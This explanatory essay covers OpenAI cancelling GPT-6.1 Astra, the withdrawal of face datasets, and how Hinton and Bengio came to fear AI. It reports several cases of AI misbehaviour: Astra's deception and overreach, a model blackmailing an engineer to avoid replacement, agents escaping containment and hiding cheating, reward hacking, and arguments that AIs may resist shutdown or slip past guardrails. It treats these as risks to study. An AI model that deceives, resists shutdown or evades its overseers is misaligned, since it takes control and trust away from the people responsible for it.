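On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been due in October, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

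OpenAI worried about what Astra itself would do, whereas in 2019 it had worried about what people would do with GPT-2. That probably made the decision to cancel Astra easier. GPT-2 would have been useful to fraudsters, but few customers want an assistant that deceives them, so the company gave up less by cancelling. A student also could not have rebuilt Astra for $50,000. Cancelling a model before release keeps that model off the market about as well as anything can, but it doesn't prevent the company from training a successor.

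Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. The same discretion would let the company release a model that everyone else would have held back. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed one remedy in 2021, a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a new model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the company would deny them access next time.

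### Recalling a dataset

Someone who withdraws published work is in a worse position than OpenAI was, because other people already have copies. The best evidence on this is about datasets, the collections of examples that researchers use to train and test AI systems.

In 2016, Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset with about 10 million pictures of people described as celebrities. Many were fairly ordinary people, and nobody had asked for their consent. DukeMTMC, from the same year, contained video of people on Duke University's campus, for testing programs that follow a person from one camera to the next. Companies tied to mass surveillance had used both datasets in research papers. Both went offline in April 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, went offline in 2020, after Vinay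 Prabhu and Abeba Birhane pointed out its offensive labels and the lack of consent.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced what happened to DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after they were withdrawn. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older dataset that its makers never withdrew. They collected papers that cited each dataset or one of its better-known derivatives, meaning an altered copy, a set of extra labels, or a model trained on the pictures. They found about 1,400 papers for each withdrawn dataset and 7,700 for the third. They sampled 20 percent of the papers for each dataset, up to a maximum of 400, and Peng went through all 946 sampled papers to record which data each had actually used.

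The table shows how often papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used the two datasets.

| Form in which the 2020 papers used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model already trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Total in the sample | 73 | 54 |

Since these are samples of about a fifth, the true totals are probably near 365 and 270. Almost nobody was still using the original DukeMTMC, and Peng and his colleagues could no longer find a copy of it. But 63 of the 73 papers used DukeMTMC-ReID, a still-available set of pictures cropped from the same video. The original MS-Celeb-1M remained on two public archives. Another 20 online repositories offered models already trained on it, which deleting the photographs does not affect.

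Some of these papers may have been under way before April 2019, since research takes time to publish. The study also can't measure how much the datasets would have been used without the withdrawal. It therefore shows that withdrawal didn't come close to ending their use, not that it had no effect. But the study may undercount that use, because it includes only published research, and the companies that caused the scandal had no need to publish.

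The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC could have handled their withdrawals better, because neither team asked people to stop using the data. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which makes the removal sound routine. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's rules by filming outdoors and sharing the video without protections, but visitors to the dataset's page just found it gone. The licence terms disappeared along with the pages, including the one that forbade people to pass MS-Celeb-1M on. People later asked on Reddit where they could find the files.

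Tiny Images had a clearer notice, in which its makers asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. Peng and his colleagues prefer this approach, but they did not trace Tiny Images, so their work doesn't show whether more people complied. They also want conferences to make authors check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. Such a requirement seems more promising than a better notice, because a researcher who ignores a request will pay attention to a rule that can get a paper rejected. The proposal is close to what Redmon wanted from the impact statements.

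Removing every copy of a withdrawn dataset can make it harder to investigate the systems trained on it. If a face recognition system in use today was trained on MS-Celeb-1M, anyone investigating its mistakes may need to see the pictures. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who exposed the offensive labels in another large collection, have asked for ways to keep such data available for study without repeating the harm.

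### "Someone else will build it"

The prediction that someone else will do the work if a builder stops has held up well. Other people produced the next version of YOLO within two months and a copy of GPT-2 within about six, and nobody had to rebuild the withdrawn datasets. Hinton has told himself the same thing as an excuse, and builders who use that excuse are often right about the facts.

Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if everyone involved is certain that someone else will build the same thing. The value of the delay depends on its length and on what people do with it. Redmon's departure caused hardly any delay, and nobody had plans for using it. OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 by six months and learned something about releasing models, though few people had a definite job to do in that time. With Mythos Preview, the restriction gave engineers extra weeks to close security holes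 that attackers would otherwise find open.

How long a builder can delay a technology by stopping or withholding work depends mostly on how many others can do the same work. Anyone with a graphics card could continue Redmon's work, and anyone with $50,000 could repeat OpenAI's, so Leahy's decision to hold back made no difference once two other people decided differently. Only a few companies can train a model like Astra or Mythos. If one holds back, the others may still go ahead, but they are few enough that they could talk to each other or a government could regulate them. Holding back is therefore most likely to work at the frontier companies, which also have the most money to lose by doing so.

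Once copies are public, a builder can prevent very little. Withdrawing the work can at most make it less respectable and somewhat harder to find, and only if the builder says plainly why. Peng and his colleagues distinguish blame from responsibility, since the makers of a dataset may not be to blame for what a surveillance company does with it but may still be well placed to reduce the harm.

The record also makes restriction look less effective than it is. YOLO, GPT-2 and the face datasets are famous partly because so many people went on to use them. When a researcher has a dangerous idea and never mentions it, there is nothing for anyone to copy or count, even though the restriction is still working if nobody else has had the idea since.

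## What changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind?

Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed in early 2023, when it was too late to withhold his work. Textbooks had taught his methods for decades, and his former student Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist at OpenAI. Hinton could still warn people, and that has been his main work since.

### Fifty years on neural networks

When Hinton arrived at the University of Edinburgh as a doctoral student in 1972, his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was giving up on neural networks. Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU had helped convince Longuet-Higgins that programs should work on symbols instead. Hinton describes their arguments in an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). He would promise to switch to symbols if he couldn't get a network working in six months, then ask for another six when the time was up. He says he was lucky he never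 told Longuet-Higgins it would take 50 years.

Hinton was one of the researchers who introduced back-propagation. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) credits him as the first to use it to learn word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in today's language models. In 2012 he and two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than older programs, and much of the field switched to neural networks. He worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023.

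Hinton had worried about AI before, but only about what people would do with it. Lazarus (2023) reports in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton loathed autonomous weapons, feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI to spread fake news, and left a job in the United States because the State Department was funding AI research. (Hinton probably meant the Defense Department, which paid for most American AI research at the time.) Redmon had similar worries. Hinton had "always kind of ignored" the idea that machines might wipe out humanity. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he believed that brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building.

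### Hardware that dies with its knowledge

Hinton changed his mind while looking for a way to run AI on much less power. A human brain uses about 30 watts, and large digital models use vastly more, partly because digital computers are designed to follow instructions exactly. The same program has to give the same result on every machine, so manufacturers have to make the chips very precisely, and the chips use power to keep every bit at a clear 0 or 1.

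Hinton argued in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023 that a machine that learns what to do doesn't need the exactness of digital hardware. In his abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he suggests using analog hardware, which represents numbers directly as physical quantities such as voltages. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In an analog circuit, the inputs can be voltages and the weights conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a component. Current equals voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 and weights of 3 and 2, the wire carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6. A digital chip needs hundreds of operations on separate bits to get the same answer.

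But no two cheap analog components behave exactly alike. A weight set to 3 might act like 2.9 in one device and 3.2 in another. A network can learn to work with these quirks, but its weights then suit only the device it learned on and give wrong answers on any other. When that device fails, what the network learned is lost. Hinton called this mortal computation in his December 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm.

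Hinton designed the Forward-Forward algorithm partly for hardware whose irregularities nobody has described exactly. Back-propagation needs an exact description of what every unit does. Forward-Forward instead runs the network on real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that its units become more active for the real examples and less active for the fakes. It worked on small problems, but somewhat more slowly than back-propagation.

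Moving knowledge from one mortal device to another is also slow. The younger device has to learn by imitating the older one's answers, example by example, as a student learns from a teacher. Hinton had always assumed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. Then he realised that digital models already had something "much better than our brains", he says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*.

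Hinton already knew the facts behind this. Three months before he left Google, a LessWrong user, the gears to ascension, was sharing a talk of his about mortal hardware (*Hinton*, 2023). In the December paper, he treated the ability of digital knowledge to outlive its hardware as a benefit that used a lot of power and that engineers might give up. By May, it was the reason he thought digital machines might soon be much more intelligent than people.

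### How copies share what they learn

Many digital machines can run the same network with exactly the same weights. In training, each copy processes different data, and a procedure works out how each weight should change. The copies then average their changes:

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₖ) / k

Suppose two copies of a model both start with a weight of 0.500. Training on chemistry data would change the first copy's weight by +0.040, and training on law data would change the second's by −0.010. The average change is +0.015, so both copies set the weight to 0.515. After doing this for every weight, the copies are identical again, and each has learned from both sets of data although it processed only one. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

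He also puts numbers on the difference. A sentence conveys roughly 100 bits of information, a figure the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) attributes to him. When copies of a model with a trillion connections average their weights, they exchange something like a trillion bits, he says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. That is equivalent to 10 billion sentences, which would take a person about 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds without sleeping.

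Counting bits exaggerates the gap between how much digital copies and people can share. A speaker chooses a sentence because the listener needs it, while most of the bits in one round of averaging carry very little useful knowledge. Hinton may be allowing for this in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which describes digital copies as "millions of times more efficient" at sharing, a figure thousands of times lower than the raw bit counts imply.

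The sharing has other limits too. Only copies of the same network can average their weights, so two companies' models can learn from each other only by imitating outputs, as mortal devices do. Hinton says that when one copy learns something, the others know it instantly, but this is true mainly during training. The copies that answer customers' questions generally have fixed weights, so a chatbot doesn't pass on what a user has just told it to the other copies.

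Even with these limits, the advantage is large. Hinton asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a rare condition. A human doctor seeing 20 patients a day for 40 years would see about 200,000.

Hinton also compares the number of connections in a brain and in a model. A brain has about 100 trillion, a hundred times as many as the model in his example. Yet Brown reports that Hinton said in May 2023 that models know a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, this means that each connection in the model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as one in the brain. Hinton has suggested that back-propagation may therefore be a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses.

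This second argument is much weaker. "A thousand times" is an impression rather than a measurement. Someone who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds in which to train 100 trillion connections, or 40,000 connections for every second of life. A language model has far fewer connections and more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, so it has to learn more per connection. A child still learns more from each sentence. Hinton's main argument depends only on models' ability to share what they learn.

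### Jokes, speed and a 75th birthday

Hinton's other trigger was PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. It could explain why a joke was funny, which persuaded him that models understood language; the sharing had to do with his other conclusion, that they would overtake people. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him as saying that explaining jokes had always been one of his criteria for real understanding. A test chosen in advance is better evidence than a feat that merely happens to impress someone, but we have only his word that he chose this one in advance.

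The pace of progress also surprised him. In a conversation published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he said that ten years earlier he would have said a machine able to answer any question like a not very good expert was 30 years away. Such a machine arrived in about ten years.

Journalists made Hinton's departure from Google sound like a protest. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, presented it as a way for him to speak freely. Gardels, the editor of Noema, wrote that an "epiphany" about GPT-4 had led Hinton to "defect". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the same month Hinton told Google he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. GPT-4 was probably at most the final influence on his decision, since PaLM and the work on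 analog hardware came earlier.

Hinton's own explanation for leaving Google is more ordinary. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his exit so that he could speak to the *New York Times*, and he told Galanos that he left "because I was old". He also told Lazarus that he left because people who work for a company censor themselves even when nobody tells them to, and because he wanted to praise Google and would be more credible from outside. He thought Google had behaved responsibly by not releasing its chatbots until competition from OpenAI and Microsoft left it no choice, though he later told Zhao that Google also hadn't wanted to interfere with its search business. His departure is therefore very weak evidence about conditions inside the company.

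### What he regrets

On 1 May 2023, the day the *New York Times* reported his regret, Hinton told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets". He added that the decision to work on AI might have turned out to be unfortunate but had been "a wise decision at the time". The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* reports that he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that autumn that he had no regrets, because the technology could do so much good.

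By 2025 he admitted to some regret, though not guilt. He told Zhao that AI was arriving faster than he had expected and that people might not have time to learn how to coexist with it. "In that sense, I regret a bit that," he said.

In November 2026, Hinton said of AI that people might have been "better off never developing it". Besides loss of control, he was worried about a huge gap between rich and poor, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*. But Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout* (2026) reports that he said he was not a "doomer". He has not taken back his defence of the original decision, though since 2023 he seems to have become less sure that it will turn out well.

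Hinton is less convincing when he plays down his own part. He told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later, but in the same interview he estimated that only about a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas 20 or 40 years ago. He is right that somebody else would have got there eventually, but without one of the most stubborn of the hundred and the students he trained, the delay would probably have been much longer than two weeks.

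### Why would a better learner want power?

Fast learning is not dangerous in itself. A library holds more knowledge than any person, but it has no goals. Yann LeCun expects people to be able to control the machines they build.

Hinton answers that an AI agent has to set itself intermediate goals to do anything complicated, just as a person who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Some intermediate goals help an agent with almost any task, such as gaining more control over its surroundings or staying switched on, which Russell also worried about. Hinton expects a capable agent to work this out even if nobody gave it either goal. He compares the agent to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon to see its mother pick it up.

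Hinton's argument shows that power is useful for most goals, but whether an agent will seek it also depends on the downsides. An agent booking a flight gains very little by taking over the airline and risks being caught. The argument is stronger for agents with large, open-ended goals and enough ability to avoid being caught.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example of such a goal that Hinton gave in September 2026. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI decides to get rid of people, while a really smart one understands that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world. Hinton added that today's systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have. A machine can understand what people meant without caring about it, so making AI smarter may not be enough to prevent the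 first outcome.

There is some evidence that models will act to protect themselves. In one test, a model read emails suggesting that an engineer who might switch it off was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. Hinton calls this spontaneous, which is true in that nobody told the model to do it, but the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. The test therefore shows what a model can do under pressure, not how often one would do it. Hinton can also cite the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026.

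Hinton's second argument starts from competition between AIs rather than from their goals. If several very capable AIs compete and one makes more copies of itself, it will crowd out the others, as more infectious variants of a virus do. Being kind to people might not help it make copies. The argument applies only if AIs can copy themselves without permission, so it is a reason to keep control of the hardware and the weights.

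Hinton thinks that if people tried to unplug a dangerous AI much smarter than they are, it would talk the person at the switch out of it, for example by explaining that the electricity would fail and people would starve.

### Ten to 20 percent

At first Hinton didn't want to put a number on the risk. When Lazarus pressed him, he said that a person who understands very little about two possibilities should give each 50 percent, and he admitted that this was sloppy. The rule is sloppy because its answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. If AI might kill everyone, take over but keep people alive, or stay under control, the same rule gives each a third.

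He later settled on an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but reports differ on what it refers to. TechSpot reported it in April 2025 as the chance that AI takes control from people. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. The two would be equally likely only if a takeover always ended in extinction.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for training AI, said on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast that the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would get on a bus if they were told it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

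Huang is right that no data or tested theory yields a figure of 10 to 20 percent, since there have been no earlier takeovers to count. But the same is true of any other figure, including one close to zero, and people who decide how fast to build AI rely on some estimate whether they state it or not. Huang's claim about Hinton's predictions is false, since Hinton spent decades correctly predicting that neural networks would work, though he was wrong about how soon they would replace radiologists.

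The bus comparison shows that a risk can be well below 50 percent and still be too high to accept. But it is less helpful than it sounds, because a passenger can wait for the next bus and engineers can estimate how often buses crash. The story assumes that somebody knows the odds, and people who disagree with Hinton doubt that he does.

Hinton is sceptical about long-range forecasts. He compares them to driving at night in fog. If 100 yards of fog blocks 99 percent of the light from the car ahead, the driver can still see its tail-lights, but 200 yards blocks 99.99 percent and the driver sees nothing. He told Zhao that people have some chance of predicting AI three years ahead, but that ten years is "much too far". He also called people "crazy" if they were very confident that AI would turn out either well or badly. His estimate of 10 to 20 percent is best read as meaning that he is seriously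 worried and very unsure.

Hinton told the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything specific, but three weeks later he gave the paper a prediction that can be checked at the end of 2027. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said, meaning a disaster big enough to make world leaders take notice, such as an AI-driven attack that causes a massive power failure or shuts down the financial system for a while.

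### Why so late?

Hinton also admits that he missed the danger for most of his career. Wiener had published his warning about learning machines in 1960, and Russell was convinced of the danger by 2013, the year Hinton started at Google. Hinton defends himself by saying that until very recently the benefits looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain.

That explains why he wasn't frightened, but it doesn't fully excuse him for ignoring the question. Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives applies whether the machines arrive in five years or fifty, and fifty years would have been useful time to prepare. On the other hand, a younger Hinton would have had little to warn about except a method that barely worked. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) remembers an ebullient advocate of an obscure approach, and doubts that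 even Hinton then saw how far it could lead. Hinton could probably have spoken most usefully in the years after 2012, when the networks were working and he was helping to build more of them.

### What he wants people to do

In 2023 Hinton told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause, because China wouldn't stop if the West did. He now puts more hope in regulation. In September 2026 he called for independent evaluators to test models, and said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. The next month he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack. By November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down, which seems closer to braking than to steering.

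His longer-term proposal, from 2025, is to give AI something like maternal instincts. He doubts that people could keep control of a machine much smarter than they are, so they would have to build one that doesn't want to take over. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution made this possible by giving mothers hormonal rewards for looking after babies, an inability to bear their crying, and real concern for them. In 2023, however, he had told Lazarus that the same example offered little comfort, because mothers and babies are much closer in intelligence than people and future machines would be.

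A superintelligent machine could presumably rewrite its own code and remove its maternal instinct. Hinton replies that most mothers would refuse to have theirs turned off, because they know their children would suffer. His reasoning is good, but it applies to any goal. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would protect that idea just as carefully, so its designers would have to get the instinct right before the machine became too capable to correct. If one of these machines did go wrong, Hinton would rely on the others to restrain it.

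He hasn't explained how to build the maternal instinct. Evolution took millions of generations and had room for failures. Mothers also overrule their babies constantly, which is fine because babies grow up, but people in Hinton's scheme never would. They would have no way to stop the machine and would depend on it continuing to care about them. According to an article clipped by teamgerd, he had earlier suggested analog hardware as a safer choice because analog machines can't merge what they have learned. But a company that chose it would give up the advantage that alarmed him, and its competitors would have little reason to follow.

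The most practical part of the proposal is cooperation between countries. No government wants AI to take over, so Hinton suggests that each country's researchers test ways of preventing it on their own best models, then share the methods that succeed without revealing how the models work. This depends on his belief that making AI kinder is more or less separate from making it smarter. So far the two have often gone together. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and much more useful, which gave companies a reason to build bigger ones.

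## What changed Yoshua Bengio's mind?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and LeCun, explains his change of mind mainly in psychological terms. He says he had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years but avoided facing them because he wanted to feel good about his work. Hinton mostly cites facts about digital hardware, which Bengio also accepts.

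### Looking the other way

Bengio began research in 1986, hoping that a few simple principles would explain intelligence. His work on attention, a way of weighing words, helped lead to the invention of transformers, which rely on it. He was also interested in ethics early on. He helped bring about the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

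Bengio was slower to worry about losing control of AI. In an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He followed the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would enjoy large benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures without knowing what such machines would be like.

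When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. This was awkward for him because he had written papers about what neural networks still lacked for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. He now expected human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

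Bengio reasonably shortened a forecast that had just missed by decades, but 90 percent was a lot of confidence to place in a 15-year window for someone who had just been so surprised. A year later he was more careful and acknowledged that progress might stall.

Bengio had a grandchild who was 20 months old at the time of the post. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he hadn't taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought that this child might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion that leads a person astray, and that it takes another emotion to do so. In his case, love for his children countered his desire to feel good about his work.

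By October 2026, Bengio was describing his earlier thinking more harshly. In an open letter to AI researchers, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

### How far to trust the account

Bengio and the press disagree about what he told the BBC. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost." In August he wrote that he had never told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost over his life's work. The wording he gave instead matches the first part of Fortune's quotation but omits the part about feeling lost. He may have been objecting only to the headline, which added "over life's work". Either way, the disputed statement was less than three months old, and a motive from 2019 is much harder to check.

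His account has also become simpler over time. In 2023 he described a concern that grew gradually over a winter and spring, and he told TIME much the same that August. In the 2026 letter, the "cognitive dissonance" became too much after ChatGPT came out, and "at that moment" he had no choice. The earlier version is more believable, since he gave it closer to the events and it includes the unflattering detail that he began by looking for ChatGPT's failures.

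A bigger change is in how he describes his old belief that human-level AI was far off. In 2023 he mostly presented it as an honest mistake. By April 2026 he was saying that he had been "hiding behind" it. An honest mistake would explain a good deal, because most AI researchers made the same one. But it doesn't explain everything, any more than it did for Hinton, because Bengio had read and understood Russell's argument. He also wrote in 2023, well before the letter, that he had been "somehow looking the other way". But he gave up the belief within months of seeing good evidence against it, which someone engaged in motivated reasoning might not have done. Probably he was sincerely wrong about the timing, and didn't check because he wanted to feel good about his work.

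Bengio had a reason to stress the motive in 2026, because the letter is addressed to researchers he wants to quit their jobs, and confessing to a fault is a polite way to suggest that the reader has it too. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that people who fear AI get a similar diagnosis, that they have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed, and said the only honest course was to answer the other side's arguments one by one.

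Love for a grandchild can lead a person to consider an argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right, and it could equally make someone overrate a danger. Bengio admitted in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

### Answering the reassuring arguments

Bengio opened his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by writing that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. In July 2024 he published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which goes through 13 kinds of objection.

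One objection is that companies will build only well-behaved AI, because nobody wants to sell AI that misbehaves. Bengio replies that developers who face a very uncertain risk can easily convince themselves they will find a solution. He also doubts that good intentions are enough. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal and a safety rule in ordinary language. If the AI can't reach the goal while obeying every reasonable reading of the rule, it has to search for a reading that allows it to, as a tax lawyer looks for loopholes, and a very capable AI would be better at this than any lawyer.

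Another objection is that the worry resembles Pascal's wager, in which a possible infinite loss justifies acting however small its probability. Bengio answers that the probabilities aren't small. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. That answers the objection, though researchers' guesses are weak evidence about the true figure, as he partly concedes.

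Most of his replies rest on precaution. He argues that nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than people, so those who say it will be fine ought to have very strong evidence. This is a persuasive case for spending more on safety, but it helps less in deciding how much risk is too much, and Bengio's answers to that question vary. He told 80,000 Hours that even a 1 percent chance of something terrible was unacceptable, and he wrote in the 2026 letter that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Taken literally, the second standard would rule out his own alternative, which he hopes will be about 99.999 percent safe against deception.

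### A machine that explains

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It could help scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy AIs, and help people build more capable machines safely. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

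He thinks current language models pick up goals that nobody chose, in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who try to stay alive and protect their friends. Then companies use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and a model can learn to chase the reward as the CoastRunners boat did. (He once showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that said only "Reinforcement learning is evil.")

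Scientist AI would use the same kind of neural network and mostly the same text, but LawZero would first label the text. It would mark almost everything as something somebody said, with the source and date where possible. It would use a different wording for facts about the world, such as checked proofs and the output of computer programs, and for guesses about facts nobody has recorded. During training, the system would have to explain why people said what they said, partly by estimating whether it was true.

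Bengio's example is the claim that the Earth is flat. A language model that continues a page from a flat-Earth forum will probably write that the Earth is flat. Scientist AI would use Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose everything else the system has learned puts the odds of a flat Earth at 1 to a million. A forum where people claim the Earth is flat would exist with probability 0.9 if the Earth were flat and 0.3 if it were round, since some people hold false beliefs. The forum is three times as likely if the Earth is flat, so reading it only triples the odds, to 3 to a million. A user could then ask whether the Earth *is* flat, using the form reserved for facts, and get the system's own estimate instead of an imitation of the forum.

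The central safety rule is that training may reward the system only for explaining data it already has, never for what happens after it answers. If an AI were rewarded when its forecasts came true, it would have a reason to make the world easier to forecast, for instance by getting rid of people. Training it on a fixed record avoids creating that incentive.

Some forecasts still change what they predict. If voters trust an AI completely, its forecast that either candidate will win may cause that result. Bengio proposes asking what would happen if the system published a particular answer, and withholding the answer if the likely effects are harmful.

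In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main idea is that a predictor could cause serious harm only by understating danger on many questions in a coordinated way. For example, if a harmful plan needs 50 such errors, each with a one in ten chance of happening, and the errors are independent, the chance of all 50 is 1 in 10⁵⁰.

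The network's mistakes may not be independent, because it answers all the questions with the same weights, so a mistake about one is likely to show up in similar ones. Bengio and colleagues don't assume full independence, but their bound does need dangerous predictors to be very rare, and they argue for this without proving it in general. They also measure safety against the best estimate the data allow, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. They list what the labelling of the text must achieve but give no finished method. The proof is valuable mostly for identifying the conditions that engineers need to meet and critics can challenge.

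### From predictor to agent

The main technical objection is that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. If the goal is to clear a crowded inbox, and deleting every message has a 99 percent chance of success while archiving old newsletters has 80 percent, the program deletes everything.

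Bengio replies that he plans to build agents this way. He told 80,000 Hours that he had stressed avoiding agency too much, when companies clearly want AI that acts. His version would also have the predictor estimate how likely each action is to cause harm, and would reject any action above a limit that society chooses. If deleting everything has a 60 percent chance of doing harm, archiving has a 1 percent chance, and the limit is 5 percent, the program archives the newsletters.

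This check, which he calls a guardrail, will sometimes be wrong, and a clever agent may find its errors. If it wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that searches through a million harmful actions will find about 100 that get through. Bengio proposes two ways to reduce this risk. First, the system would also estimate how reliable its judgements are and refuse to act when it was unsure. Second, the same network would both choose actions and judge harm, so its makers could train it to avoid areas where it judges harm poorly. He admits that these measures are hopeless against an agent that somebody else builds to defeat the guardrail.

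So Bengio has a reasonable answer to the worry that a predictor will become an agent by accident, and at least a plan for building an agent on purpose. Neither prevents someone from removing the guardrail. The July paper excludes such misuse from its guarantees, and Bengio says preventing it will take international agreements. He now thinks a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship may be more likely than humans losing control of AI.

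### More hope and more alarm

LawZero began with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025). The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that Bengio thought this would pay for about 18 months of basic research. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada.

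That should be enough for Bengio's next step, showing on smaller models that his training makes them more honest without making them less capable. He plans to train some from scratch and retrain existing ones, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Capability has already been hard to measure. Most of the freely available models his team tried did worse on standard tests after almost any further training, probably because their makers had trained them too closely to those tests. A full-scale Scientist AI would cost billions. Wiblin notes that critics expect the approach to be less reliable in practice than in theory, and fear it will come too late.

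Bengio has nevertheless become more hopeful. In April 2026 he attributed this to about eight months of mathematical work, and in October he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. Yet in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he warned that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. These views are compatible, because a solution may be possible but not finished before the race is over.

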